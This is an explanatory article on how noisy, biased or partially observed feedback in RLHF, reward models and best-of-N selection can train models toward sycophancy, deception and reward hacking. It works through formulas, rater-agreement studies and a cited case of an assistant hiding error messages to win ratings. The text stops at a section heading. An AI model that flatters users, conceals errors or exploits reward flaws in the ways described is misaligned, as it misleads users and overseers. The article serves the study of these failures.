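# Noisy and Biased Feedback in AI Training, and How It Leads to Sycophancy and Deception

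## What is the feedback that trains an AI model, and how can it be wrong?

In AI training, feedback is any judgement of a model's output that developers use to change how the model behaves. It can come from a person, another AI model, or an automatic check such as a suite of software tests. Developers of chat assistants depend on feedback because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but most people can read two answers and pick the one they prefer. However, people make mistakes, have preferences that have little to do with quality, and often see only part of what the model did. Training on feedback with any of these faults can teach a model unwanted behaviour. Two behaviours of particular concern are sycophancy, in which a model agrees with or flatters its user without good grounds, and deception, in which it leads people to believe false things.

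### From one comparison to a trained model

A language model is first trained to predict text, which leaves it poor at conversation. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave a model at this stage, Meta's large Llama 3.1 405B, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied the right name, then went on to state governors, executive orders and calendar trivia. To turn such a model into an assistant, developers first train it on example questions with good answers. They then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which they fit a second model to people's judgements and use it to train the first. OpenAI's InstructGPT established this procedure in 2022, with roughly 10,000 example answers, 33,000 prompts for the judgements and 31,000 for the final training.

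For example, a shop owner might give an AI model twelve regional sales files, suggest that sales fell in March because prices went up on 1 March, and ask it to check. Sales actually began to fall in early February, and two of the files are damaged and won't open. The model writes two responses. Response A confirms the owner's theory and says the finding is based on all twelve regions. Response B says sales began to fall a month before the price rise, and mentions that only ten of the files would open. A rater, a person who judges outputs for training, reads both responses and picks one.

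Raters disagree with one another, and sometimes with themselves, so RLHF treats the choice as partly random. The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a hidden score r and sets the probability that a rater prefers A to B at

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The sigmoid function, σ, converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so an error does harm if it favours one response over the other, but not if it inflates both scores by the same amount.

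Developers estimate the scores, which nobody observes directly, with a reward model. This is usually a language model with an extra output layer that turns a prompt and a response into one number. For each comparison, developers adjust the model to reduce the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). If the model puts the chosen response one point ahead, the loss is 0.31. If it puts the rejected response one point ahead, the loss is 1.31 and the correction is larger.

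Training on preferences discards much of a rater's judgment. The chosen response need not be good, only better than the other one, and training usually ignores how strongly the rater preferred it. Lambert notes that Anthropic's early interface offered eight grades of preference, but training used only which response the rater preferred.

The last stage changes the assistant itself. Researchers call the model in training the policy, and think of it as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards responses that score well. Because the reward model is reliable only for text somewhat like the text it learned from, developers also charge the policy for drifting away from its starting point. They maximise

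average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model).

The KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when the two match, and it grows large when the policy often writes responses that the starting model would hardly ever write. The setting β determines how strongly training penalises this drift. The exact solution to this problem multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by exp(r/β), then rescales the results so they add to one.

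Suppose the starting model writes A and B equally often, and 73% of raters prefer B, so that B scores one point higher. At β = 1 the trained policy writes B 73% of the time, the same as the share of raters who prefer it. At β = 0.25 it writes B 98% of the time. Real training only approximates these figures, but a lower β does move the policy further towards the answer most raters prefer, which is useful as long as the majority is right. Optimisation pressure is the general term for how hard training or selection pushes a policy towards high reward and away from the starting model.

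Selection can apply such pressure without any training. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N responses and the user sees only the one with the highest reward. If a model flatters the user in one response out of ten, and the reward model always ranks flattery first, a single response yields flattery 10% of the time. When the same model writes sixteen responses, the user gets flattery 81% of the time, since the chance that none of them flatters is 0.9 to the sixteenth power.

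Developers can also leave out the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation, a popular way to do this, adjusts the policy using the comparisons themselves, so any flaws in the comparisons affect the policy directly.

### When the judge is not a person

A human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while Lambert estimates that one from an AI model costs less than a cent. Developers have therefore given much of the work to AI judges, which are models that score or compare outputs in place of a human rater, often using written principles or a checklist written for the specific prompt. When a task has a checkable result, developers can skip preferences and reward the model being trained whenever its program passes the tests or its calculation is correct.

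The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that human feedback, AI judges and automatic checks share a weakness because each reduces what people want to a much simpler signal. A reward model reduces many people's values to one number. An AI judge has its own blind spots, and a check that covers only the final answer gives full marks to a lucky guess.

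Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is "high-noise and low-bias" and AI data is the reverse. That may well hold as a comparison, but "low-bias" understates the bias in human data. It also fits poorly with Lambert's own list of things that sway raters: length, formatting, the opening words of a response, and agreement with the user.

### What developers want, what raters approve and what training rewards

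*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes three kinds of reward. The oracle reward is what developers truly want, such as a correct answer, and establishing it may take several experts with no time limit. The human reward is what actual raters approve, and the rater is typically one person under time pressure. The training reward is what the reward model predicts raters would approve. Developers use raters because experts cost too much, and they use a reward model because raters cost too much as well, but the reward model picks up the raters' weaknesses.

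In the sales example, the oracle reward is higher for response B, which is correct and candid about the damaged files. Response A can still win, and how it wins matters a great deal.

Suppose the rater is near the end of a shift, misses the date in B, and clicks on A. This error is noise, meaning it has no consistent direction, and the same rater may err the other way on the next pair. A single mistake makes the rater's approval differ from what the developer wants, and if there are few comparisons, it also distorts the reward model's scores. Over many judgements, such mistakes average out.

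Now suppose the raters are alert but like to see a user's theory confirmed. Say B deserves a one-point lead for quality, but A's agreement with the user is worth a point and a half to the average rater. A then leads by half a point, and B wins only 38% of comparisons. This is bias, an error that favours some feature of a response regardless of its quality. Collecting more comparisons does not help. Even a reward model that fits a million of them perfectly will score A above B, because the raters prefer A on average. The effect may depend on who does the rating. Lambert relays a question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers, since an answer that agrees with the user then also agrees with the rater.

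A fair and attentive rater can also have sensible reasons for picking the worse response if they see only part of what the model did or knew, a condition called partial observability. Here, the rater sees the two final messages but not the log, which shows that two files failed to open. A looks more thorough because it appears to cover twelve regions, while B covers ten. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this by replacing the true value of each response in the Bradley-Terry formula with the value the rater expects, given what is on the screen. In the paper's example, an assistant installs software and can send error messages to a place the user never sees. If the user takes the absence of error messages as a good sign, the assistant gets a better rating for hiding errors than for showing them.

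Like bias, partial observability can't be fixed by collecting more data, because raters who see the same incomplete information will tend to make the same mistake. Raters who favour agreement need better judgement or better instructions, but fixing partial observability requires showing raters the information they lack, such as the log.

Noise and bias can overlap in practice. Wen and colleagues point out that overloaded raters fall back on shortcuts and approve responses that are assertive, sycophantic or long, so fatigue can lead to bias as well as noise.

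The reward model also makes mistakes that no rater would make. Lambert mentions policies that learned to repeat rare tokens (fragments of text) because a quirk of the reward model gave them high scores. These failures are fairly easy to catch because anyone who reads the output will reject it. Wen and colleagues consider errors that raters share more harmful, because the output then fools the people checking it.

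### Reward hacking, sycophancy and deception

Reward hacking occurs when a policy scores well on a reward without doing what the designers wanted the reward to measure. In the best-known case, which Wen and colleagues cite, a boat in a video game earned points by circling and hitting the same target over and over. Wang and colleagues report that some researchers use the term only when true performance falls as the measured reward rises. The broader sense is more useful here, because a model may exploit a flaw in the reward while still improving in some respects. Over-optimisation is a related condition in which a policy fits its feedback so closely that it also fits the feedback's errors. Usually, real quality rises for a while and then declines, even as the reward keeps rising.

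Sycophancy is harder to define. An update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the word familiar to the public in April 2025, but researchers had been using it for several different things. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) counts five ways of measuring it and notes that the ordinary word implies calculated insincerity for personal gain, a motive nobody has established in a language model. Defining sycophancy by behaviour avoids assuming a motive. A model is sycophantic when it agrees with, praises or defers to a user where the facts or sound judgement do not support it. Agreement is not itself a fault, and response A's verdict on the shop owner's theory would have been right if the theory had been right.

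Here, deception means systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, such as high reward. Isolated mistakes do not count, and the definition does not require the model to intend anything. Lang and colleagues note that other researchers' definitions do require intent. Calling a model deceptive under those definitions takes more evidence.

Response A shows why these distinctions matter. Its claim about the price rise is false, but it is an ordinary mistake if the model misread the dates. A different answer could have misled the owner using only true statements, by saying that prices went up on 1 March and that March sales were below January's, while leaving out February. Response A's claim to have used all twelve files would be a lie only if the model had registered that two of them failed and made the claim anyway.

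That last condition is difficult to test from the outside. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) offers a partial method, which counts agreement with a wrong claim as sycophantic only if the model answers a neutral version of the question correctly. This rules out ignorance but doesn't show whether the model aimed to please or to mislead, or had any aim at all.

Errors in feedback are common. In the study by Wen and colleagues, raters with three minutes per question misjudged about four answers in ten even before the model was trained with RLHF. Models do not learn all of their raters' errors. A stray click among thousands of comparisons may have no effect, but if most raters share a mild preference, enough optimisation can make the model act on it nearly every time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces sycophancy to the preferences themselves and not to any failure in modelling them,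 though its analysis assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation. If that is correct, a more accurate reward model would not fix sycophancy, because it would reproduce the raters' preference for agreement more accurately.

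## How reliable are human judgements of AI answers?

People, even experts, often disagree about which of two AI answers is better. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recruited 16 people with at least a master's degree to compare long AI-written research reports. At least three of them independently judged each of 5,651 pairs. Two experts judging the same pair chose the same report 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs.

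Two people who chose at random would agree half the time, so researchers usually correct for chance with a statistic called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 0 when people agree no more often than chance would predict, and 1 when they always agree. For the research reports, it is (0.714 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.43. The experts had a difficult task because Lv and colleagues had kept only the two best reports for each question. Agreement also varied by subject, with a kappa of 0.50 for law and 0.35 for the arts.

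Raters seem to agree even less about ordinary chat. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) analyses the individual votes behind two preference datasets. In MultiPref, four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs, with a kappa of 0.27. In HelpSteer2, three to five people judged each of about 12,000 pairs, with a kappa of 0.39. Both figures use a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily, so they are only roughly comparable with the 0.43. Raters split over which response was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. The original public release of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with high disagreement, which made its raters look more consistent than they were. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) notes that Anthropic's researchers had already reported high disagreement in their own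 preference data in 2022.

Agreement tends to rise when raters answer a narrower question. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), pairs of annotators checked responses for one specified kind of violation and agreed 88.9% of the time, a kappa of 0.76. Even on emotional support, a personal subject, the two experts in *What Users Cannot See* (2026) reached a kappa of 0.80 when they rated how soothing a response was. Nine annotators who scored 300 responses for *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) had an average correlation of 0.967, compared with 0.158 for the 16 experts in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026). Those experts gave nearly every answer close to full marks, so they had only small differences to disagree about. No single number describes the reliability of human raters, but an overall preference between two decent answers, the judgement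 usually collected for RLHF, is among the harder things to agree on.

### Mistakes and differences of taste

An agreement rate such as the experts' 71.4% does not show why people disagree. One possibility is that every pair contains a better report, which 83% of experts recognise and 17% miss. Another is that everyone recognises the winner in 43% of pairs, while opinion splits evenly on the other 57%. In both cases, two experts would agree about 71% of the time, and three would all agree on about 57% of pairs. But in the first case, collecting more votes would identify the better report, and a perfect model could match the majority of three experts on 92% of pairs. In the second, more votes would not produce a clear winner for most pairs, and a perfect model would match the majority of three experts only 71% of the time.

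Lv and colleagues call 71.4% a practical upper bound for models that learn from their labels, which assumes something close to the second case. Their model reaches 65.7%, and whether that is near its limit depends on what causes the disagreements.

Zhang and colleagues read samples of the chat response pairs that divided raters to find out why they disagreed. The most common factor was the amount of detail in a response, which played a part in 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. For example, one user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and raters had to choose between 356 words of considerations and a 53-word answer saying that it depends on the person. Formatting played a part in 20% of disagreements in MultiPref and 32% in HelpSteer2, and prompts with more than one sensible reading in 20% and 22%. Errors in a response, which some raters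 may have missed or forgiven, played a part in 14% and 24%. These percentages overlap because a disagreement could have several causes.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preference and vague prompts, and that it is a mistake to treat it as random error. The researchers categorized each pair by reading it themselves, and they agreed only moderately on which categories applied (a kappa of about 0.59), though it is hard to see how a rater could be wrong in the necklace example.

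### What a reward model learns from people who differ

Developers usually pool raters' choices, either by taking a majority vote or by treating each vote as a separate training example, so the reward model is trained without information about who voted for what. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models both ways and found that the models favoured one response about as decisively when raters had split as when they had agreed. Even when most raters called a pair of responses in the MultiPref dataset a tie, a model trained on majority votes gave the response it scored higher a 66% chance of winning on average, compared with 79% when raters agreed on a winner.

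Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out what such a model learns in theory. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, income or instructions. They prove that, given unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks responses by their Borda count, a quantity from the theory of voting:

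Borda count of A = the average, over all other responses B, of the share of raters who prefer A to B.

This can lead a chatbot to leave out useful information. In the paper's example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on applying to college, and asks its customers whether they like to hear about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States. Suppose 80% of the customers are well off and find the information a slight nuisance, so each loses one unit of value, while each of the others gains ten. Mentioning the grant then adds 1.2 units per customer on average. But 80% of the votes go against it, so the reward model scores mentioning the grant about 1.4 points lower than leaving it out, and training makes the chatbot less likely to mention it.

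Votes don't record how much the choice matters to each rater. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can reliably recover average value from comparisons alone when hidden context affects the ratings. They show that even when most raters prefer the more valuable response in every possible pair, the pooled ranking can still place a less valuable response first.

Pooling works well when raters' idiosyncrasies are independent and have the same spread for every response, because the pooled ranking then matches the ranking by average value. Giving strong preferences more weight also has risks, since a small group with extreme views could outvote everyone else.

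Siththaranjan and colleagues also demonstrated the effect of pooling on real data. In one half of a dataset from Anthropic, raters had chosen the more helpful of two responses, and in the other half, the less harmful one. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and a third on both together, without indicating which instruction applied to each comparison. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful help. The model trained for helpfulness preferred the harmful response 52.4% of the time, and the one trained for harmlessness did so 3.7% of the time. The combined model did so 25.1% of the time, a compromise that neither group of raters had been asked to make.

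Developers who mix datasets from different places run the same risk on a larger scale. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compared seven such datasets. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks complex data down into a few recognisable features, on the differences between paired responses. A language model described each feature, and the researchers estimated how strongly it predicted raters' choices between responses of equal length. On LMArena, a public site where visitors vote on chatbot answers, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, but raters in Anthropic's dataset preferred responses that deflected unethical requests. Flippant jokes made a response more likely to win on LMArena and Reddit and less likely to win in Anthropic's data. Raters within a single dataset also differ. In Community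 Alignment, they strongly preferred lists to paragraphs overall, but an estimated 18% tended to prefer paragraphs.

### Length, formatting and a confident tone

Several of the leanings that most raters share have little to do with whether an answer is right.

Formatting is perhaps the clearest source of bias in human judgements. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) found in *From Lists to Emojis* that human evaluators, like AI ones, favour lists, links, bold text and emojis. After controlling for length, Movva and colleagues found that headings, lists and bold type raised a response's chance of winning on LMArena by 19 percentage points.

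*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that raters scored longer responses higher until the responses became repetitive. But longer answers often contain more, so the raters may have been rewarding substance. To separate length from substance, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite responses, exaggerating one feature while keeping the rest as constant as possible. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The majority chose the padded version only 33.7% of the time and the jargon-filled version only 20.9% of the time. Reward models chose the version with a list in 89.5% of cases, and the human majority chose it about as often.

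These participants may have been more careful than most raters, as they had to justify each choice in writing and could judge no more than three pairs. Still, the results suggest that people do not much like length for its own sake. But reward models trained on ordinary preference data picked the padded version 60.1% of the time. A reward model can apparently learn a stronger preference for length than its raters have, because padding is hard to distinguish from substance in ordinary data.

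A confident tone causes a more serious problem because it makes raters less likely to notice mistakes. Hosking and colleagues told several language models to write either authoritatively or cautiously and uncertainly, and hid these instructions from the raters. One group of crowd-workers marked each response for errors, and another scored its overall quality. The researchers then checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. Crowd-workers missed factual errors in general, but they missed more in assertive responses and fewer in hesitant ones. They judged the hesitant responses to contain more factual errors than responses written in the ordinary way, although the researchers found fewer in the hesitant ones.

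Overall quality scores rose with perceived assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), although good answers may simply sound more assured. Movva and colleagues found a similar pattern in Anthropic's data, where expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered a response's chance of being preferred by 14 percentage points. But in PRISM, which has many conversations about contentious subjects such as abortion, asserting a definite opinion also lowered that chance, by 8 points, and declining to express any view lowered it by 14.

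Many of these biases arise because checking answers takes effort. In an earlier part of their study, Hosking and colleagues compared overall scores with separate reports of ten kinds of error. Unjustified refusals lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Raters can spot a refusal at a glance but have to do research to identify a false claim. The researchers instructed the error-checkers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but paid them only 60 pence for each pair of responses. Inattention does not explain the results, because raters scored deliberately mismatched answers lower over 97% of the time. They also marked those answers down for factual errors and self-contradiction, which don't depend on whether an answer fits its prompt. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form an overall impression first and let it influence their other judgements.

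Paying raters to spend longer than the three minutes per question that Wen and colleagues allowed can help only so much. A rater who lacks the knowledge to spot a false claim may still have nothing to judge by except how well the answer reads.

### Agreement with the user

The best-known evidence that raters reward agreement comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 comparisons at random from the helpfulness half of Anthropic's dataset and had GPT-4 describe how the two responses in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy, assertiveness and agreement with the user's views. They then fitted a logistic model that predicts the rater's choice from those descriptions alone:

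P(A over B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃).

Each φ is 1 if response A shows more of the feature, −1 if response B does, and 0 if they do not differ. The researchers estimated each weight α from the data, initially assuming that any feature was as likely to hurt a response as to help it.

Using 23 simple descriptions, the model correctly predicted 71.3% of the raters' choices that were not used to fit it. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same dataset, predicted about 72% correctly. Because the simpler model did nearly as well, its weights are worth taking seriously.

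No single feature had a large effect. A response with the strongest feature would beat an otherwise equal response about 56% of the time, 6 percentage points above chance. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, though the top feature varied with the details of the analysis. Other things being equal, Anthropic's raters also preferred truthful responses, so they rewarded both truth and agreement, which conflict only when the user is wrong.

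A shift from 50% to 56% corresponds to a lead of about a quarter of a point in the Bradley-Terry formula, far less than the 1.5 points that agreement added in the sales example. An effect this small would change the result only in close comparisons, although optimisation can magnify it.

The analysis shows only correlation, and it relies on GPT-4 for every description, including the judgement of truthfulness. If GPT-4 failed to recognise a false claim that flattered the user, the analysis could find an effect of agreement where there was none, or miss a real one. The agreement feature also includes agreement with users who were right, which is not sycophancy.

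Newer studies give mixed results. Movva and colleagues found that optimistic framing and leaving out criticism raised a response's chance of winning by 12 points in the Community Alignment data, while a critical stance helped on Reddit. Bharadwaj and colleagues wrote prompts that expressed an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy, and rewrote responses to exaggerate their agreement with it. People chose the sycophantic version about half the time. The rewriting could be heavy-handed (one sample response praised the user's "insightful question" about exercise), so the result may be weak evidence about subtler agreement, but it suggests that people don't penalise obvious flattery much. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues found that biases towards length, sycophancy and overconfidence persist in five high-quality reward models, though a reward model's faults need not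 all come from its raters.

Sharma and colleagues also ran a more demanding test, in which raters had to choose between a true answer and a persuasive false one. They used 266 common misconceptions, about half from a question set called TruthfulQA and a podcast that debunks health fads, and the rest from GPT-4. In each prompt, a user stated a misconception and asked for comment. One response corrected the user and explained the mistake. The other agreed with the user. To make this second response convincing, the researchers had a model write 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Five crowd-workers judged each pair without internet access.

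People usually preferred the correction over the sycophantic answer, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognise as false, measured by how likely Claude 2 rated each one to be true. The crowd-workers did not hold the misconceptions themselves, or at least had not voiced them, so their errors look more like a failure to tell a good argument from a bad one than a wish to be agreed with. A rater who shares the user's belief might well do worse. On the other hand, each sycophantic answer was selected as the most persuasive of 4,096, so ordinary ones may be easier to reject.

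Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 on the same pairs. This reward model had learned from a mixture of human and AI judgements. For the hardest misconceptions, it scored the sycophantic answer higher than the explained correction 45% of the time. They also tested bare corrections, which told the user that the claim was wrong without saying why, and the sycophantic answer scored higher than those 95% of the time. At least with this reward model, a true answer evidently needs to be well argued to win.

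### The rater's own state

Every bias so far concerns the response. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that the rater's condition may matter as well. Someone who has spent weeks labelling distressing material under pressure might come to prefer different answers from someone who is rested, perhaps warmer and more immediately reassuring ones. Their version of the Bradley-Terry formula gives each response a score that depends on the rater's state, and the training data then reflect an average:

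share preferring A to B = average over rater states s of σ(r(A, s) − r(B, s)).

For example, a user describes a quarrel with a sister. Response A takes the user's side, and response B gently suggests that both may have been at fault. Suppose B scores one point higher than A among rested raters, so 73% of them choose it, and one point lower among strained raters, so 27% of them choose it. If one rater in five is under strain, B wins 64% of comparisons. If three in five are, B wins 45%, and the reward model learns to prefer A.

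Strain adds noise if it shifts raters' judgements in different directions, and bias if working conditions keep pushing many of them the same way. Developers who look for unreliable raters by checking who disagrees with the rest would miss this bias, because the strained raters would agree with one another.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk explicitly present this as a hypothesis, with predictions and a plan for an audit, and have not measured an effect. Most public evidence of psychological strain among annotators comes from content moderation and safety labelling. Much less concerns people who compare chatbot answers, although the same workers may move between these jobs. Testing the idea properly would require records of what each rater had been working on, for how long and with what breaks. Public preference datasets rarely include these, and some do not identify the rater.

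## When does random error in feedback matter?

Misclicks and lapses of attention weaken what a reward model learns, but on their own they do not reverse it. Take a pair of responses in which raters would choose the better one with probability p if they made no slips. Let slips reverse a share e of all choices, whichever response they favour. The better response then wins in two ways: the rater prefers it and makes no slip, or prefers the other and slips. Adding the two gives

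observed share = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p.

Suppose the better response would win 90% of comparisons without noise (p = 0.9), and 20% of labels are flipped at random (e = 0.2). The better response then wins 74% of the recorded comparisons, and its lead in the Bradley-Terry formula, the log-odds log(p / (1 − p)), falls from 2.20 points to 1.05. A policy that starts out writing both responses equally often and is trained at β = 1 ends up writing the better one 74% of the time instead of 90%. Lowering β to about 0.48 would restore the 90%, so on this pair a developer could offset the noise by optimising harder.

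Subtracting one half from each side of the formula shows why the direction survives:

observed share − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½).

Random slips in raters' choices shrink every majority by the same factor, and they can overturn a majority only if they reverse more than half of all choices. The overall ranking also stays the same, because it depends on each response's average share of wins, and slips change all those averages by the same formula.

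The leads do shrink, and large ones shrink proportionally more. When e is 0.2, no response can win more than 80% of recorded comparisons, so no lead can exceed 1.39 points. A response that would win 99% of comparisons without errors sees its lead fall from 4.60 points to 1.35, while one that would win 60% sees its lead fall from 0.41 to 0.24. The first lead goes from eleven times the second to less than six times. Noisy data therefore make a serious fault look less serious, relative to a small one, than raters think it is.

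### Paying for noise, and correcting it

A weaker signal takes more data to detect. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, put a limit on how far a policy can fall short of the best one when it learns from randomly flipped comparisons. For a simplified kind of policy, and with a training loss that corrects for the flips, the limit is proportional to

1 / (1 − 2e) × √(d / n),

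where d is the number of parameters and n the number of comparisons. Keeping the limit where it would be without noise takes 1 / (1 − 2e)² times as many comparisons. That is 2.8 times as many if slips reverse 20% of choices, and 25 times as many at 40%. These multiples describe a worst-case guarantee, so the cost in practice could be lower.

The corrected loss works by subtraction. Let L be the usual loss for a comparison as recorded, and L′ the loss if the label were the other way round. The corrected version is

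((1 − e)L − eL′) / (1 − 2e).

For example, if a reward model scores the better response one point higher than the other, its loss on that pair is 0.31 without noise. With an error rate e of 0.2, the corrected loss is −0.02 when the label is right and 1.65 when it is wrong. Since labels are right 80% of the time, the average is 0.8 × (−0.02) + 0.2 × 1.65, which is again 0.31. The correction doesn't make individual labels more accurate, but on average the model trains as if every label were correct.

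An older method, called "conservative", uses the loss (1 − e)L + eL′, which adds the reversed loss instead of subtracting it. This makes a model less confident, which can guard against overfitting, but it does not undo the noise. In the example with p = 0.9, ordinary training on the noisy labels gives a lead of 1.05 points, the conservative loss shrinks that to 0.59, and the corrected loss recovers 2.20. In experiments on film-review sentiment and on Anthropic's preference data, Chowdhury and colleagues found that their correction worked better under added noise than either alternative.

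Their method requires a value for e, which developers would have to estimate or tune. It also assumes that e is the same for every pair, which is the assumption most likely to fail. For example, raters might make no errors on 80% of pairs. On the other 20%, the worse response is the more confident one, and errors flip 60% of choices. The average error rate is then only 12%. But on those pairs, a response that would win 90% of the time without errors wins 42%, and a correction that assumes a 12% error rate everywhere lowers this to 39%, because it moves every majority further from 50%, including mistaken ones. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) treats the preference probabilities as uncertain, which improved robustness to noisy preferences in its tests, but no adjustment of this kind can detect from the labels alone that a consistent majority is wrong.

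### How selection turns noise into error

Random errors that average out over many comparisons may not average out in the response a system chooses. Suppose a system picks whichever of sixteen responses a reward model scores highest. The responses vary in true quality with a standard deviation of 1, and each score includes an independent error that also has a standard deviation of 1. If both follow a bell curve, the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of sixteen draws from a bell curve is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score is about 2.5 above the mean. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average each accounts for half of the top score, and the chosen response's true quality is only about 1.25 above the mean.

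The reward model's error averages zero across all sixteen responses but 1.25 in the winner, because choosing the top score favours responses that the model overrates. A perfect reward model would have picked a response 1.77 above average. The noise therefore lowers the winner's quality by about half a point, while making it look better than the response a perfect model would have picked.

When data are limited, raters' random mistakes can leave errors in a reward model's scores, and these errors are fixed once the reward model's training ends. The same error then recurs every time the policy writes an affected type of response, and training can reinforce that type of response.

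With bell-shaped errors, choosing from more responses still helps, because true quality keeps rising at half the rate of the score. Rare but large errors can have a much worse effect. The table compares two reward models by the average true quality of the response each would select. The first has the bell-shaped errors just described and ranks 75% of random pairs correctly. The second scores 99% of responses perfectly but adds ten points to the other 1%, regardless of their quality. It ranks 99% of random pairs correctly.

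| Responses to choose from | Reward model with 75% accuracy | Reward model with 99% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| 16 | 1.25 | 1.51 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.09 |
| 200 | 1.94 | 0.83 |

The more accurate model is the better choice when there are few responses to select from, but a much worse choice when there are many. Among 200 responses, at least one usually gets the undeserved bonus, and the selected response is about as good as the one a perfect model would pick from three. Developers commonly test reward models by measuring their accuracy on random pairs, which does not detect this problem.

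Errors are heavy-tailed when extreme values occur far more often than they would under a bell curve. A KL penalty offers limited protection against such errors. Raising the probability of a response from one in a million to one in ten produces a KL divergence of only about 1.1, less than the 1.8 or so produced by choosing the best of sixteen responses. If the reward model overrates that response by 100 points, the average reward rises by 10, far more than the penalty of about 1.1 at β = 1, even if true quality does not rise.

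### Over-optimisation curves

To measure this rise and fall in language models, researchers need to know the true reward, which they cannot observe when people do the rating. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, got around the problem by letting a large "gold" reward model stand in for people. It labelled comparisons, a second reward model learned from those labels, and the researchers optimised against the second while tracking the score from the first. As optimisation went on, the gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning they fitted the curve

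gold reward = d(α − β log d), where d = √KL(policy ‖ starting model).

Here α and β are constants that depend on the reward model and its data, and this β is not the penalty setting. The gold reward rises quickly at first, peaks when log d reaches α/β − 1, and returns to its starting level when log d reaches α/β. If the formula holds exactly, a policy loses its whole gain when its KL divergence is about 7.4 times what it was at the peak.

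The gold model labelled comparisons without noise, always preferring the response it scored higher, so the decline occurred without any rater error. A reward model trained on a limited number of perfectly consistent labels still makes errors, and optimisation exploits them. Cleaner labels would therefore reduce the problem but not remove it.

The KL penalty did not change the trade-off either. Gao and colleagues found that it raised the learned reward model's score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably raise the gold score. In their setup, the penalty only limited how far the policy moved along the same curve. Dropping the reward model also doesn't help much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found that the same formula fits direct preference optimisation, with GPT-4's judgements used in place of the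 gold score.

How far a developer can safely push depends on how much preference data there is. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model training as choosing among responses whose qualities follow a bell curve, using M comparisons and a KL budget of K. They prove that the average gain in true quality cannot exceed

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2sM)}),

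where σ is the standard deviation of quality and s is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The best-of-sixteen example fits comfortably: a KL divergence of 1.8 permits a gain of at most 1.9, and noise-free selection achieves 1.77.

Random noise in the labels lowers the constant that multiplies the gain training can guarantee, but does not change the shape of this law. Because of the logarithm in the law, doubling the gain once data are the limiting factor means raising the number of relevant comparisons to roughly the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. Pushing K well beyond the logarithm of the amount of data brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. When Aouad and colleagues trained reward models of up to 4 billion parameters on as many as 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the law explained 97% to 99% of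 the variation in results. But their proof assumes that quality follows a bell curve, and it compares the best results training could achieve with given amounts of data, so it does not rule out the sort of collapse in the table.

### Checks that make mistakes

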